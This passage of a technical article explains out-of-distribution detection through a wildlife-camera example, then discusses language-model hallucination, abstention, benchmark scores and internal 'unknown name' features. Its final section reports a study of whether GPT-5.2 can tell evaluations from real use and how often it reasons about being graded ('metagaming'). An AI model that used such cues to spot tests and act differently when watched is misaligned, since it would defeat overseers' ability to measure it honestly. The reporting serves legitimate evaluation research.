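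The ordinary test images come from test sets in which every class is equally common, so tail classes have a large influence on the average. But at the reserve, servals would make up only about 1% of the photographs, and a detector that flagged every serval could still have an excellent AUROC. Published averages therefore can't be compared directly with averages from the field.

The benchmarks also contain few of the rare inputs that cause trouble outdoors. Their tail classes are rare because researchers deleted most of the training images, but the test images are as clear and varied as in any other class. Real servals may be rare in the data partly because they appear at night, far from the camera or behind grass. A detector should accept a familiar species in unfamiliar conditions as valid, and doing well on horses and ships after training on few images of them doesn't show that it will.

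### Checks at the reserve

The reserve should measure false alarms and accuracy separately for each species, using photographs from visits that were not in the training data. The figures for rare species will be uncertain. If the detector flags two of ten serval photographs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 56%. Grouping rare species gives a more precise estimate. With ten species and ten independent photographs of each, an observed rate of 20% has a standard error of 4 points. However, the group rate can be low even if the detector nearly always flags one of the species.

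The developers can also test the detector by treating a known rare species as if it were new. They train one model with the reserve's 40 leopard photographs and another without them, set both detectors to flag the same share of other animals, and test both on new leopard photographs. Suppose the detector flags 60% of the leopards when the model hasn't trained on the species and 50% when it has. Training on leopards then made little difference, and most of the flags are due to how leopards look. A useful detector would flag far fewer leopards once the model had trained on them.

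They should repeat this with several species, because a leopard is easier to confuse with a serval than a porcupine is. If they start from a pretrained network, its training data may already include thousands of leopards, so leopards would not be entirely new to it. They should also remove leopards from any collection of example outliers, or the detector will have an unfair advantage. The test measures how well the detector finds new animals. To find out how it handles trucks, the reserve needs actual pictures of trucks.

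Once the cameras are running, a ranger can check a random sample of alarms and record whether each photograph shows a known species, a new species, something outside the task or a bad picture. If many of the alarms are servals that the classifier labelled correctly, the reserve can relax the threshold for that label or let those photographs through with a note for the ranger.

The ranger should also check some photographs that raised no alarm. Liu and colleagues' results suggest starting with those labelled as the most common species, because accepted outliers tend to end up there. If 300 random photographs labelled "impala" all show impala, the rule of three puts the share of mistakes under that label below about 1%.

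## Setting an alarm threshold when novel inputs are rare

A ranger can't look at every photograph, so the reserve has to decide how unusual one must be to justify an alarm. Suppose a photograph is novel with probability q. Without an alarm, the expected cost is q times the cost of a miss. With an alarm, it is 1 − q times the cost of a false alarm. Comparing the two and applying Bayes' rule gives a condition for raising an alarm on photograph x:

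π × p(x | OOD) × cost of a miss > (1 − π) × p(x | in-distribution) × cost of a false alarm

If one photograph in 1,000 is novel and a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, an alarm is justified only when the photograph x is at least about 50 times (999 ÷ 20) as probable among novel photographs as among ordinary ones.

Developers who pick a threshold without considering π or the relative harm of misses and false alarms still make an assumption about them. At a novelty rate of 1%, the same threshold of 50 is right only if a miss is about twice as bad as a false alarm. Some research measures also contain such an assumption. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) defines "detection error" as a detector's lowest error rate when ordinary and novel inputs are equally common, so π is 50%.

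### Bishop's evenly spread novelties

The rule needs p(x | OOD), which the training photographs can't supply. In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, Christopher Bishop (1994) worked on this problem for neural networks that monitored oil flow in pipelines. In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang and Wischik (2022) explain that Bishop treated detection as a choice between two sources of data and gave novel inputs the same density everywhere. In *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems*, Smyth (1993) had already used Bayes' rule for fault monitoring, with prior estimates of how often data would come from an unknown source.

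If c is the constant density of novel inputs, the rule is to raise an alarm when

p(x | in-distribution) < c × π ÷ (1 − π) × (cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false alarm)

This is the familiar method of flagging low-density inputs. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) proves that no other score has a higher AUROC if novel inputs are spread evenly. *FLatS* (2023) argues that most distance-based detectors make the same assumption, because they too estimate only the density of ordinary inputs.

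Bishop assumes that novel inputs are spread evenly over a bounded range. This is an entropic prior, because the even distribution has the highest entropy of any distribution over that range. Like the even prior over animals, which depended on whether the list contained species, genera or orders, it depends on the choice of coordinates. In the earlier brightness example, ordinary photographs had a density of 2x at brightness x. Suppose π is 10%. If novel photographs are spread evenly over x, the dark photograph (x = 0.1) has a 36% chance of being novel and the bright one (x = 0.9) has a 6% chance. If they are spread evenly over x⁴, the chances are 0.2% and 15%.

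The assumption also needs a limit on the range of possible inputs. With 20 features, doubling the range of each one divides c by about a million, and the density threshold falls by the same factor. The ranking of the photographs doesn't change, so AUROC is the same whether or not the range was sensible. Developers often avoid this calculation by choosing the threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary inputs, but that leaves out π and the costs.

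Järve and colleagues suspect that there are always coordinates in which novel inputs are evenly spread, but finding them would require knowing how the novel inputs are distributed. In their experiments, the features of a trained network were a fairly good choice. With CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data and CIFAR-100 as the novel data, the AUROC was 0.869, but it fell to 0.731 when they swapped the two.

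### One novel photograph in a thousand

Suppose the cameras take 100,000 photographs, and the reserve's detector accepts 95% of the ordinary ones and flags 40% of the novel ones. At a novelty rate of 0.1%, it raises 5,035 alarms, of which 40 are for novel photographs.

| Novelty rate | Novel photographs | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 40 | 4,995 | 0.8% |
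| 1% | 1,000 | 400 | 4,950 | 7.5% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 4,000 | 4,500 | 47% |

The detector's FPR@95 and AUROC are the same in every row because neither depends on how many inputs are novel. FPR@95 is 60%, the share of novel photographs the detector misses, and AUROC is about 0.84 if the scores of familiar and novel photographs follow bell curves of equal width. *What Information Matters?* (2026) warns that AUROC can look too optimistic when novel inputs are rare, and recommends a measure based on precision, the share of alarms that are real. Precision depends on the novelty rate, so *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) reports it separately for each rate.

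Catching more novel photographs would hardly help. Even if the detector caught all 100 at the lowest novelty rate, only 2% of its alarms would be real. For half its alarms to be real while it caught 40 of the 100, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.04%. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, likewise concluded that the false-alarm rate limits the performance of software that looks for break-ins to computer systems.

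An alarm from the reserve's detector multiplies the odds of novelty by 0.40 ÷ 0.05, or 8. At a novelty rate of 0.1%, checking every alarm is therefore worthwhile only if a miss is at least 125 times as bad as a false alarm. This may be true if the ranger needs two seconds to check each photograph and the novel animal could be the first record of an endangered species.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every alarm is costly when intruders are rare, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It studies policies based on waiting times instead. The reserve could also wait for more evidence. If the same animal passes three cameras and each raises an alarm, the chance that it is novel rises to 34%, provided the detector's errors are independent across cameras. They probably aren't, because a serval with odd markings looks odd on every camera.

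### Limiting false alarms without knowing π

A *conformal* test limits false alarms whatever the novelty rate is. The developers set aside n ordinary photographs for calibration and don't use them in training. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, give each new photograph the value

p = (1 + number of calibration photographs at least as unusual) ÷ (n + 1)

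If 20 of 999 calibration photographs are at least as unusual as the new one, its p-value is 21 ÷ 1,000, or 2.1%. An ordinary photograph is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,000, so the chance that its p-value is 5% or less is at most 5%. The developers can flag every photograph with a p-value of 5% or less and expect false alarms on no more than 5% of ordinary photographs. This works with any detector, even one whose scores are poor estimates of probability.

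The lowest possible p-value is 1 ÷ (n + 1). A false-alarm rate of 0.04% would therefore need at least 2,499 calibration photographs.

The limit also holds only on average over the calibration sets the developers might have drawn. With 999 photographs, the actual false-alarm rate typically differs from 5% by about 0.7 percentage points, and with 99 photographs by about 2.2. Bates and colleagues offer a stricter version that holds, with a chosen level of confidence, for the calibration set the developers actually have, but it can catch fewer novel inputs.

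The p-values are not independent, because they all share one calibration set. This matters if the reserve combines them to test whether a month's photographs contain anything novel. Bates and colleagues show that Fisher's test, a standard way to combine p-values, then gives too many false alarms. When the batch is three times as large as the calibration set and both are large, a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% has an actual rate of 20.5%.

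The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* limits the share of alarms that are false and does not require π. It sorts the p-values of m new photographs from lowest to highest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most α × k ÷ m, and flags the k photographs with the lowest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that, on average, at most a share α of the flagged photographs are ordinary.

The procedure achieves this by flagging nothing when the evidence is weak. Suppose the reserve sets α to 10% and has 999 calibration photographs and 100,000 new ones. The procedure would raise no alarms unless at least 1,000 new photographs were more unusual than every calibration photograph. If only 100 are novel, even a perfect detector would find about 200 such photographs, half of them ordinary, so there would normally be no alarms. The reserve would need a much larger calibration set.

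None of these guarantees limits the number of misses. A detector that assigned scores at random would meet the 5% limit on false alarms and catch about 5% of trucks.

### When the ordinary animals change

The limit on false alarms holds only if the calibration photographs resemble the ordinary photographs taken later. *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift* (2026) notes that, for a fixed detector, only the distribution of scores for ordinary inputs has to match between calibration and deployment. The limit therefore still holds if only π changes, but it can fail if the mix of ordinary species changes.

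The detector described earlier flagged 5% of ordinary photographs overall but 80% of servals. If servals went from 1% to 5% of ordinary photographs, its false-alarm rate would rise from 5% to 8%, even though servals looked the same as before.

The developers can give more weight to calibration photographs of animals that have become more common. Here, each serval would count about five times and every other animal 0.96 times. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) gives an example where weighting brought the share of false alarms back to its 10% limit. But the weights must be right, and every kind of ordinary input must have had some chance of appearing in the calibration data. For example, weighting can't correct for missing aardvarks if the calibration cameras stood where aardvarks never go.

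Some changes in the ordinary data are less harmful. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (2026) simulated a shift in one variable. False discoveries did not increase when the variable's average changed or its spread grew. They tended to exceed the limit when the spread shrank, but stayed close to it even when the variance was halved.

Another option is to compare each photograph with one species at a time, so that the species' frequencies no longer matter. *MMDCP* (Lin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate distance for each class in a method designed for label shift. A photograph counts as novel if it is unusual for every known species. Rare species make this difficult. With ten serval photographs for comparison, the lowest possible p-value is 1 ÷ 11, or 9%, so at a 5% threshold the test could never rule out a serval and would never raise an alarm. That threshold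 requires at least 19 photographs of every known species.

### Referring doubtful photographs as well

The ranger should also see ordinary photographs that the classifier is likely to mislabel. Bishop (1995), in *Neural Networks*, describes the usual *reject option*, which refers an input to an expert if its highest class probability is below a threshold. *Selective classification with OOD detection* handles doubtful and novel inputs together.

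Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, derive the best rule when the costs and both distributions are known. Measured in units of one wrong label, it refers a photograph if

r(x) + L × π ÷ (1 − π) × p(x | OOD) ÷ p(x | in-distribution) > cost of referring an ordinary photograph

Here r(x) is the chance that the label would be wrong for an ordinary photograph, and L is how much worse it is to label a novel photograph than to refer it.

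Suppose L is 1 and the penalty for referring an ordinary photograph is 0.2. The table shows the results of applying the rule to the four photographs from the earlier confidence-score example, with invented density ratios.

| Photograph | r(x) | Density ratio | Total at π = 0.1% | Total at π = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear serval | 0.024 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Blurred serval | 0.335 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
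| Truck in fog | 0.009 | 500 | 0.51 | 5.06 |
| Mud-spattered truck | 0.003 | 50 | 0.05 | 0.51 |

The rule refers the blurred serval and the truck in fog at both novelty rates. It refers the muddy truck only at the higher rate, so at the lower rate that truck may be labelled "serval".

*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule of the same form. It shows that using a confidence threshold alone can lead to arbitrarily bad decisions, because a classifier's probabilities leave out the chance that the animal belongs to an unknown species. Suppose a photograph has a 60% chance of showing an unknown species, a 36% chance of a serval and a 4% chance of a leopard. The classifier can only choose between serval and leopard, so it gives serval a probability of 90%. A second photograph has a 60% chance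 of showing a serval and a 40% chance of a leopard, so the classifier gives serval 60%. A confidence threshold of 80% would refer the second photograph and accept the first, even though the first is more likely to be labelled wrongly.

Franc and colleagues tested the combined score on synthetic data, requiring it to accept at least 70% of ordinary inputs and at most 20% of novel ones. Its error rate on the accepted ordinary inputs was 13.3%, compared with 15.7% for the density ratio alone, although both had an AUROC of 0.88. The classifier's uncertainty alone couldn't meet both requirements at once.

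Developers who set limits in this way don't need to know π, but they still need examples of novel inputs to check how many the system accepts. The limits also do not show how many of the referrals to the ranger will be worthwhile. Narasimhan and colleagues instead limit the share of all inputs that the system may refer, which suits a reserve whose ranger can check only 50 photographs a day.

### Choosing a threshold for a range of novelty rates

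Unlabelled photographs generally give only a lower bound on π, the share of inputs that are novel. D'Alimonte and Cornford (2007), in *Outlier detection with partial information*, estimate the largest share of the data that could have come from the known source and treat the rest as novel. In their test on 200 radiation measurements that included a simulated leak, the estimate of π varied from 4% to 14% between runs, but every run flagged the same three sites.

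Their rule flags a measurement if it is more likely to be novel than ordinary, which treats misses and false alarms as equally bad. In a radiation emergency, a miss is probably much worse, so a lower threshold would make more sense.

Suppose the reserve knows only that the novelty rate π lies between 0.1% and 10%. A false alarm carries a loss of 1 unit, a miss 20 and a correct alarm 0. The table gives the expected loss per 1,000 photographs for several settings of one detector. The last column is the average over novelty rates of 0.1%, 1% and 10%, treated as equally likely.

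| Setting | False-alarm rate | Novel inputs caught | Cost at π = 0.1% | Cost at π = 1% | Cost at π = 10% | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarms | 0% | 0% | 20 | 200 | 2,000 | 740 |
| Strict | 1% | 18% | 26 | 174 | 1,649 | 616 |
| Standard | 5% | 40% | 62 | 170 | 1,245 | 492 |
| Lenient | 20% | 71% | 206 | 256 | 760 | 407 |
| Very lenient | 45% | 90% | 452 | 466 | 605 | 507 |

The lenient setting has the lowest average cost. For a fixed setting, the expected cost is linear in π, so the average depends only on the mean of the prior. That mean is 3.7% here, and most of it comes from the 10% rate. If the ecologists gave the 10% rate only a one-in-ten chance and split the rest equally between the other two rates, the mean would be 1.5% and the standard setting would be best.

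Minimising the worst possible cost means choosing the very lenient setting, because its highest cost, 605, is lower than that of any other setting. This method in effect assumes that π is 10%. If π turns out to be 0.1%, the ranger will check about 450 ordinary photographs in every 1,000, although only about one of the 1,000 will be novel.

The reserve could instead minimise the worst *excess* cost, the cost beyond that of the best setting for the true π. The excess is at most 186 for the lenient setting, but can reach 432 for the very lenient one and 640 for the standard one. This rule therefore selects the lenient setting, as averaging does here, but doesn't require the ecologists to say how likely each novelty rate is.

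A small random check may help more than choosing better among these methods. If the ranger looks at 300 random photographs and finds nothing novel, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1% for π. The standard setting then has the lowest worst-case loss, and the false-alarm rate falls from 45% to 5%.

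## Can language models recognise unfamiliar inputs?

The reserve can check which species its classifier was taught. This is much harder with a language model, whose training data include a large part of everything people have written. An input can be unfamiliar to such a model in three ways:

- *An unfamiliar fact.* Someone asks an ordinary question, such as when a local politician was born, but the training text never gave the answer.
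- *An unfamiliar kind of task.* Someone explains the rules of a game invented that morning and asks for the best move.
- *An unfamiliar setting.* The facts and the task are ordinary, but the circumstances are new to the model, as when a company connects it to its own software or tests it in a simulated office.

A model may recognise one kind and miss the others. Most of the evidence below concerns facts.

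### Facts that the training text states once

Developers first train a language model to predict a very large collection of text, a stage known as *pretraining*. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that a well-calibrated pretrained model must produce some *hallucinations*, or plausible falsehoods, even if its training text contains no mistakes. With at least 99% probability,

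error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2 ÷ m − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. The singleton rate is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by N. The theorem assumes that:

- each question has one right answer, picked at random from the possible ones, so no pattern links the answers;
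- there is only one way to write each answer;
- the training text always gives the right answer or "I don't know";
- users ask each question as often as it comes up in the training text.

Birthdays come close to meeting these assumptions. Addition doesn't, because a model can learn the rule and apply it to new numbers.

Suppose the training text states birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of those statements are about people whose birthday appears only once. The singleton rate is then 20%. A birthday has 364 wrong answers, so the second term is 0.5 percentage points, and the third is 1.5 points. Subtracting both shows that a perfectly calibrated model (δ = 0) gives a false birthday at least 18% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model comes close to this minimum, with an error rate of at most 20.1%. With only one million statements and the same singleton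 rate, the guaranteed minimum falls to 7.7%.

The singleton rate is a share of statements, not of people. If the text mentions one celebrity's birthday 91 times and nine other people's once each, nine of the ten people are singletons, but the rate is only 9% because they account for nine of the 100 statements.

The theorem builds on Good–Turing estimation, which uses the singleton rate to approximate the chance that the next question concerns a person whose birthday the text never gave. For that person, the forecast with the lowest expected log loss gives all 365 dates the same probability, and so has the highest possible entropy. But a model that writes text has to pick one date, and it will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

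### Abstention and the scoring of tests

A model that answered "I don't know" about every birthday missing from its training text would make no mistakes about them. But that answer would appear far more often in its output than in the training text. In the example, δ would rise to about 20 points and the guaranteed minimum would disappear. The theorem therefore doesn't make hallucinations inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate.

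Pretraining discourages this kind of abstention. If δ is not zero, the model can lower its log loss by scaling the probabilities of its more likely statements up or down, so training pushes δ towards zero. Developers can teach the model to abstain afterwards, in *post-training*.

Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage language models from saying "I don't know". Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave partial credit.

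They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold, t, and that a wrong answer should lose t ÷ (1 − t) points. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. (The paper lists two, which doesn't match its formula.) A model with a 30% chance of being right would then lose 1.8 points on average by guessing, whereas under the usual scoring it would gain 0.3. The rule works like the ranger's cost threshold. It gives developers a reason to train models to abstain, but a model can follow it only if it can distinguish a 30% chance of being right from a 90% one.

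### Estimating the answers a model hasn't given

One way to judge whether a question is unfamiliar to a language model is to ask it several times. Suppose a model gives ten answers about someone's birthday: 3 March four times, 3 May twice, and four other dates once each. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next answer will be a new date is the number of dates given only once divided by the total number of answers, which is 4 ÷ 10, or 40%.

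Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, built a method on this estimate. It also estimates how much one more answer would reduce the missing mass, using the number of answers that appeared exactly twice:

expected reduction = 2 × answers seen twice ÷ (number of answers)²

In the example, this is 2 × 1 ÷ 100, or two percentage points. The method stops sampling when the expected reduction becomes too small, which leaves more computation for questions where further samples would help.

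It then returns a set of answers, which may include the label "everything else". As in the conformal tests described earlier, the developers set a threshold on calibration examples, here questions with known answers. The set contains the right answer with a chosen probability, such as 95%, if "everything else" counts as containing every answer the model didn't give. Suppose the right answer is missing from the samples for 12% of the calibration questions. To miss the right answer on no more than 5% of the questions, the method must add "everything else" on at least 7%. It adds the label first to questions with the highest estimated missing mass.

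A set that includes "everything else" amounts to "I don't know", so a good method produces few such sets. Noorani and colleagues compared their method with two earlier ones, CLM and SCOPE-Gen, using the same average number of samples for each. The table shows the share of sets that included "everything else".

| Task | Target coverage | New method | CLM | SCOPE-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems | 95% | 16% | 70% | 61% |
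| Reasoning about dates | 70% | 25% | 32% | 51% |
| Identifying shapes from drawing commands | 60% | 7% | 40% | 38% |

The researchers had to add the label to the earlier methods, which were not designed for it. The results also varied a lot between random splits of the questions, and the advantage over CLM on dates was within that variation.

The missing mass covers answers that the model might still give, and these may not include the right one. If all ten answers are 3 March, the estimate is zero even if the date is wrong. The calibration questions correct for such mistakes on average, but only if later questions resemble them, as with the reserve's calibration photographs.

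### Features for known and unknown names

Researchers have also looked for signs of unfamiliarity inside the network. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used *sparse autoencoders*, which split a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers asked Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google, for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

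In all four categories, some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. The main "unknown" feature responded to the misspelled "Michael Joordan", and the main "known" feature to "Michael Jordan". The "unknown" features were also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The models probably had not learned facts about those songs, so these features can indicate unfamiliarity even when the relevant facts were not available in training.

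The researchers then altered the features in the smaller chat model while it answered 100 questions about unknown names:

- When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, the model declined to answer almost every question.
- When they removed that feature's effect from the network, it declined far less often.
- When they strengthened the "known" feature, it declined slightly less often, and in one example it invented facts about a player who doesn't exist.

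Strengthening the "unknown" feature also reduced attention to the name in the parts of the network that retrieve facts. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1. The alterations were about twice the size of the network's whole internal signal at that point. The experiments therefore show that these features can control whether the model answers, but not how much they normally affect this.

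Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the pretrained model, and those features also affected the chat version. This suggests that pretraining already produces a signal of unfamiliarity and that post-training teaches the model to abstain in response to it. That would fit Kalai and colleagues' account of why pretrained models guess.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to decline are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model declined to answer when asked which sport was played by Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to it. When the researchers activated the features for known answers, the model named a sport, such as chess.

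The mechanism can fail when a name is only somewhat familiar. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous paper he didn't write. The familiar-name features were less active than for Michael Jordan, but apparently active enough to suppress the default refusal. When the researchers inhibited those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

A model can recognise a name and still get facts about it wrong. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a follow-up on languages other than English, gives the example of Gemma confidently placing the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when asked in Arabic. Altering the entity recognition features still affected this wrong answer.

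A better signal would indicate whether a particular answer is likely to be wrong. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that is more active before wrong answers than before right ones. On questions the model did answer, the feature separated the two with an AUROC of 0.732. That is better than guessing, but a check based on this feature would still miss many wrong answers.

### How often current models abstain

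*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests factual recall and penalises wrong answers but not abstentions. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Its "hallucination rate" is wrong answers as a share of all questions the model didn't get right, including those it declined or answered only in part.

Net scores have risen quickly. Artificial Analysis (2025), the company that runs the test, reported in November 2025 that the best models scored only slightly above zero. By April 2026, the best score it listed was 33. In early December 2026, its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first with 67, even though this version of the test is harder because it leaves out questions that most models had learned to answer.

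The table breaks down the results for three Anthropic models. The figures for the first two come from Artificial Analysis (2026) and use the older questions. The shares of wrong answers follow from the published rates and scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4% | 22.0% | 12.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 23.8% | 9.0% | 72.6% |
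| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | about 57% |

Fable 5.1 gave more right answers than Fable 5 but also more wrong ones, so their net scores were the same. Fable 5.2 gave far fewer wrong answers than either, but when it lacked the right answer, it still gave a wrong one more than half the time.

Other models abstain much more reliably. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have hallucination rates of 4%, the lowest on the list. LFM3-1.7B is third at 8%, although it is very small for a language model, with only 1.7 billion parameters. A low rate on its own can be misleading, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. The net score can also mislead, because it can rise while abstention gets worse. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Opus 5 scored seven points higher than its predecessor, but its hallucination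 rate rose by 14 points to 50%.

Figures from different tests are not comparable, even when they share a name. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%. Later that day, OpenAI changed it to 2% and lowered the previous model's rate from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI described the changes as fixes to make the numbers its best estimate of the models' performance.

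### Does scale solve the problem?

Larger models can recall more facts. Artificial Analysis (2026) generally finds a strong relationship between size and accuracy on AA-Omniscience among models with public parameters. If a model can answer nearly everything people ask, it rarely needs to abstain. Fable's wrong answers fell from 22% to 12% even though the questions were harder. This supports the view, although Anthropic may have changed much more than the model's size.

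The opposing view is that scale lets a model recall more facts but always leaves some that it can't. With more text, the chance that the next fact is new falls, but perhaps only slowly, as with new species at the reserve. Text also can't include events that happen after it was written. And as models improve, people may ask them about more obscure things, including facts the improved models still can't recall.

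The late-2026 figures fit both views, because the views concern different questions. Scale reduces the number of wrong answers, but there is little sign that it helps a model recognise when it lacks the information to answer. Fable's hallucination rate went up and then down while its accuracy rose, and a very small model has one of the lowest rates. Whether a model abstains seems to depend more on how developers train it than on how much it has learned.

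### Unfamiliar tasks

These results provide little evidence about unfamiliar tasks. The questions in AA-Omniscience are about obscure facts, but answering a factual question is a very familiar task. The singleton theorem also assumes that users' questions follow the training distribution. Kalai and colleagues expect even higher error rates when the questions don't follow it, and they list unusual prompts as a separate cause of errors.

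"What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" is an odd example, because it is a well-known riddle. A version with two pounds of feathers may be a better test, because a model might treat it as the original and answer that the feathers and lead weigh the same, much as Claude treated a half-familiar name as a known one.

Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and told it to give the number if it knew. In each of ten trials it answered two or three rather than abstaining. The right answer is one. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. The researchers therefore think that DeepSeek-V3's weakness mattered more than the unfamiliarity of the task. It is impossible to tell from a wrong answer alone whether the cause was a weak model or an unfamiliar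 task.

Developers could test this directly with a version of the leopard experiment suggested for the reserve. They would invent a kind of puzzle, train one copy of a model on examples of it, and train another copy on something else. Before each new puzzle, both copies would estimate their chance of solving it. If the second copy gave estimates as high as the first but solved far fewer puzzles, it would not be recognising that the task was unfamiliar. The test should measure how many puzzles each copy solves, as well as its estimates, because a model that can work out the rules of a puzzle should not decline it just because the rules are new.

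### Telling tests from real use

The best evidence on whether models recognise their setting comes from the deployment-simulation study described earlier, which replayed old conversations with a model. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete conversations it had produced and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. Separately, another monitor looked for *metagaming*, which means reasoning about how someone might be checking or grading the work.

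| Source of the conversation | Labelled an evaluation | Showed metagaming |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Simulated use | 5.12% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 1.5% |

GPT-5.2 could therefore identify traditional tests almost perfectly when asked. Its written reasoning suggests it relied mainly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it labelled as evaluations mostly involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

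Recognising exam questions and programming tests is a different skill from noticing something unusual. Such tests are common in public text, so a model can learn to recognise them as it would any other category. Similarly, a wildlife classifier with a "vehicle" category can identify trucks, but this doesn't show that it would notice a kind of object it had never seen. A model in a truly new setting might find no familiar cues and treat the setting as ordinary.

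When asked, GPT-5.2 identified nearly every conversation in the mathematics tests as an evaluation (first column), but metagaming appeared in only 1.5% of them. The model may have recognised the others as tests without writing about it, or it may never have considered whether they were tests.

As with the reserve's alarms, most conversations labelled as evaluations would be ordinary ones if evaluations were rare. If one conversation in 1,000 were an evaluation, fewer than 2% of GPT-5.2's "evaluation" labels would be correct.

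OpenAI concludes that models don't seem able to distinguish simulated conversations from real ones. The similar rates in the table support this only for the question the researchers asked: whether a conversation looked like an evaluation. A detector that looked for flaws in the simulation might do better. The comparison also had GPT-5.2 replay conversations from its own deployment, so the earlier replies were in its own style. In an actual forecast, a new model continues conversations that an older model began, and it might recognise the older model's replies as unusual.
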